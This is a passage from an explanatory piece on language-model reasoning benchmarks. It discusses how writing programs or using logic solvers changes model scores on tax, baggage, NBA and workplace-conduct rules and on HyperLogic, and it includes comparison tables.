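A model can fail these benchmarks for reasons other than poor reasoning, such as odd wording, a tight output limit or a subtraction whose order the sentence leaves unclear. Failure also matters only for natural tasks that need the skill being tested. A tax form, for example, breaks a long calculation into numbered lines, so a taxpayer never has to hold ten steps in mind. A model that fails ten-step problems might still fill in the form correctly.

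### When a model may write a program

A model with access to code could also avoid a long calculation by translating LogiNumSynth's facts and rules into formulas and running a short forward-chaining program on them. Once the translation was correct, greater depth would add only a fraction of a second, and a 22-digit product would be as easy as a two-digit one. The settings that make the benchmark hard would then affect little except the length of the text.

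The score would mostly measure translation, which the generator also makes easy because every rule has one of a few forms. The remaining errors would tend to come from sentences like the one about "the difference between" two numbers.

In natural problems, translation is often the hard part. Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each set of rules into a logic program once. For each question, a language model then only extracted the facts, such as a bag's weight, and a solver program applied the rules:

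| GPT-OSS-120B | Baggage | Tax | NBA | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 38% | 7% | 25% | 95% |
| Extracting facts for the solver | 100% | 31% | 48% | 96% |

On the tax problems, three other models, including one with only 8 billion parameters, also scored exactly 31% with the solver. Since the models differ widely in ability, the translated tax rules, which all four shared, probably limited their scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. A mistake in a shared translation affects every taxpayer it covers, not just a single answer as a slip in one model's working would.

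The solver made no real difference in the fourth domain, where a model judges whether a workplace situation breaks a conduct policy. The policy has simple rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The difficulty is deciding whether the behavior described counts as working under the influence, and the language model still has to do that when it extracts the facts.

Having each model write its own program is less reliable. GPT-5.1 reached 40% this way on RuleArena's baggage problems, a score that Nair and colleagues take from *DeonticBench* (2026). That benchmark has 6,232 tasks on US taxes, immigration and housing law and airline baggage. Models can answer directly or write a Prolog program, and the best models still did poorly on the hardest tasks. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up the relevant laws as they worked. The best results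 improved, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks.

HyperLogic compares the two ways of working on the same problems. Its 100 hard problems have too many possible cases to check by hand, and their texts average 8,700 Chinese characters. In one condition, models answered directly. In another, they had up to three hours in a sandbox, a contained computer environment where they could write and run code:

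| Model (2026) | Hard problems, direct | Hard problems, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% |

Letting models write code changed their ranking as well as their scores. Kimi K3 was nearly 10 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol when both answered directly, but about level with it when both could write programs. Most programs were plain Python that listed possible cases and filtered them with handwritten rules, and few models chose a dedicated logic solver. Giving models a library for stating logic problems helped five of the seven tested and hurt the other two. A solver finds the exact answer to the problem as the model states it, so a mistranslated rule leads to a wrong answer.

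Allowing code therefore changes what a benchmark measures. When a model can run code, a generated problem mainly tests whether it can turn tidy sentences into formulas, and a harder test would need rules as untidy as a tax code. Without code, the same problem tests how many steps the model can carry out by itself. That matters for a model that has to reason without tools, but it is weak evidence of what the same model could do with them.
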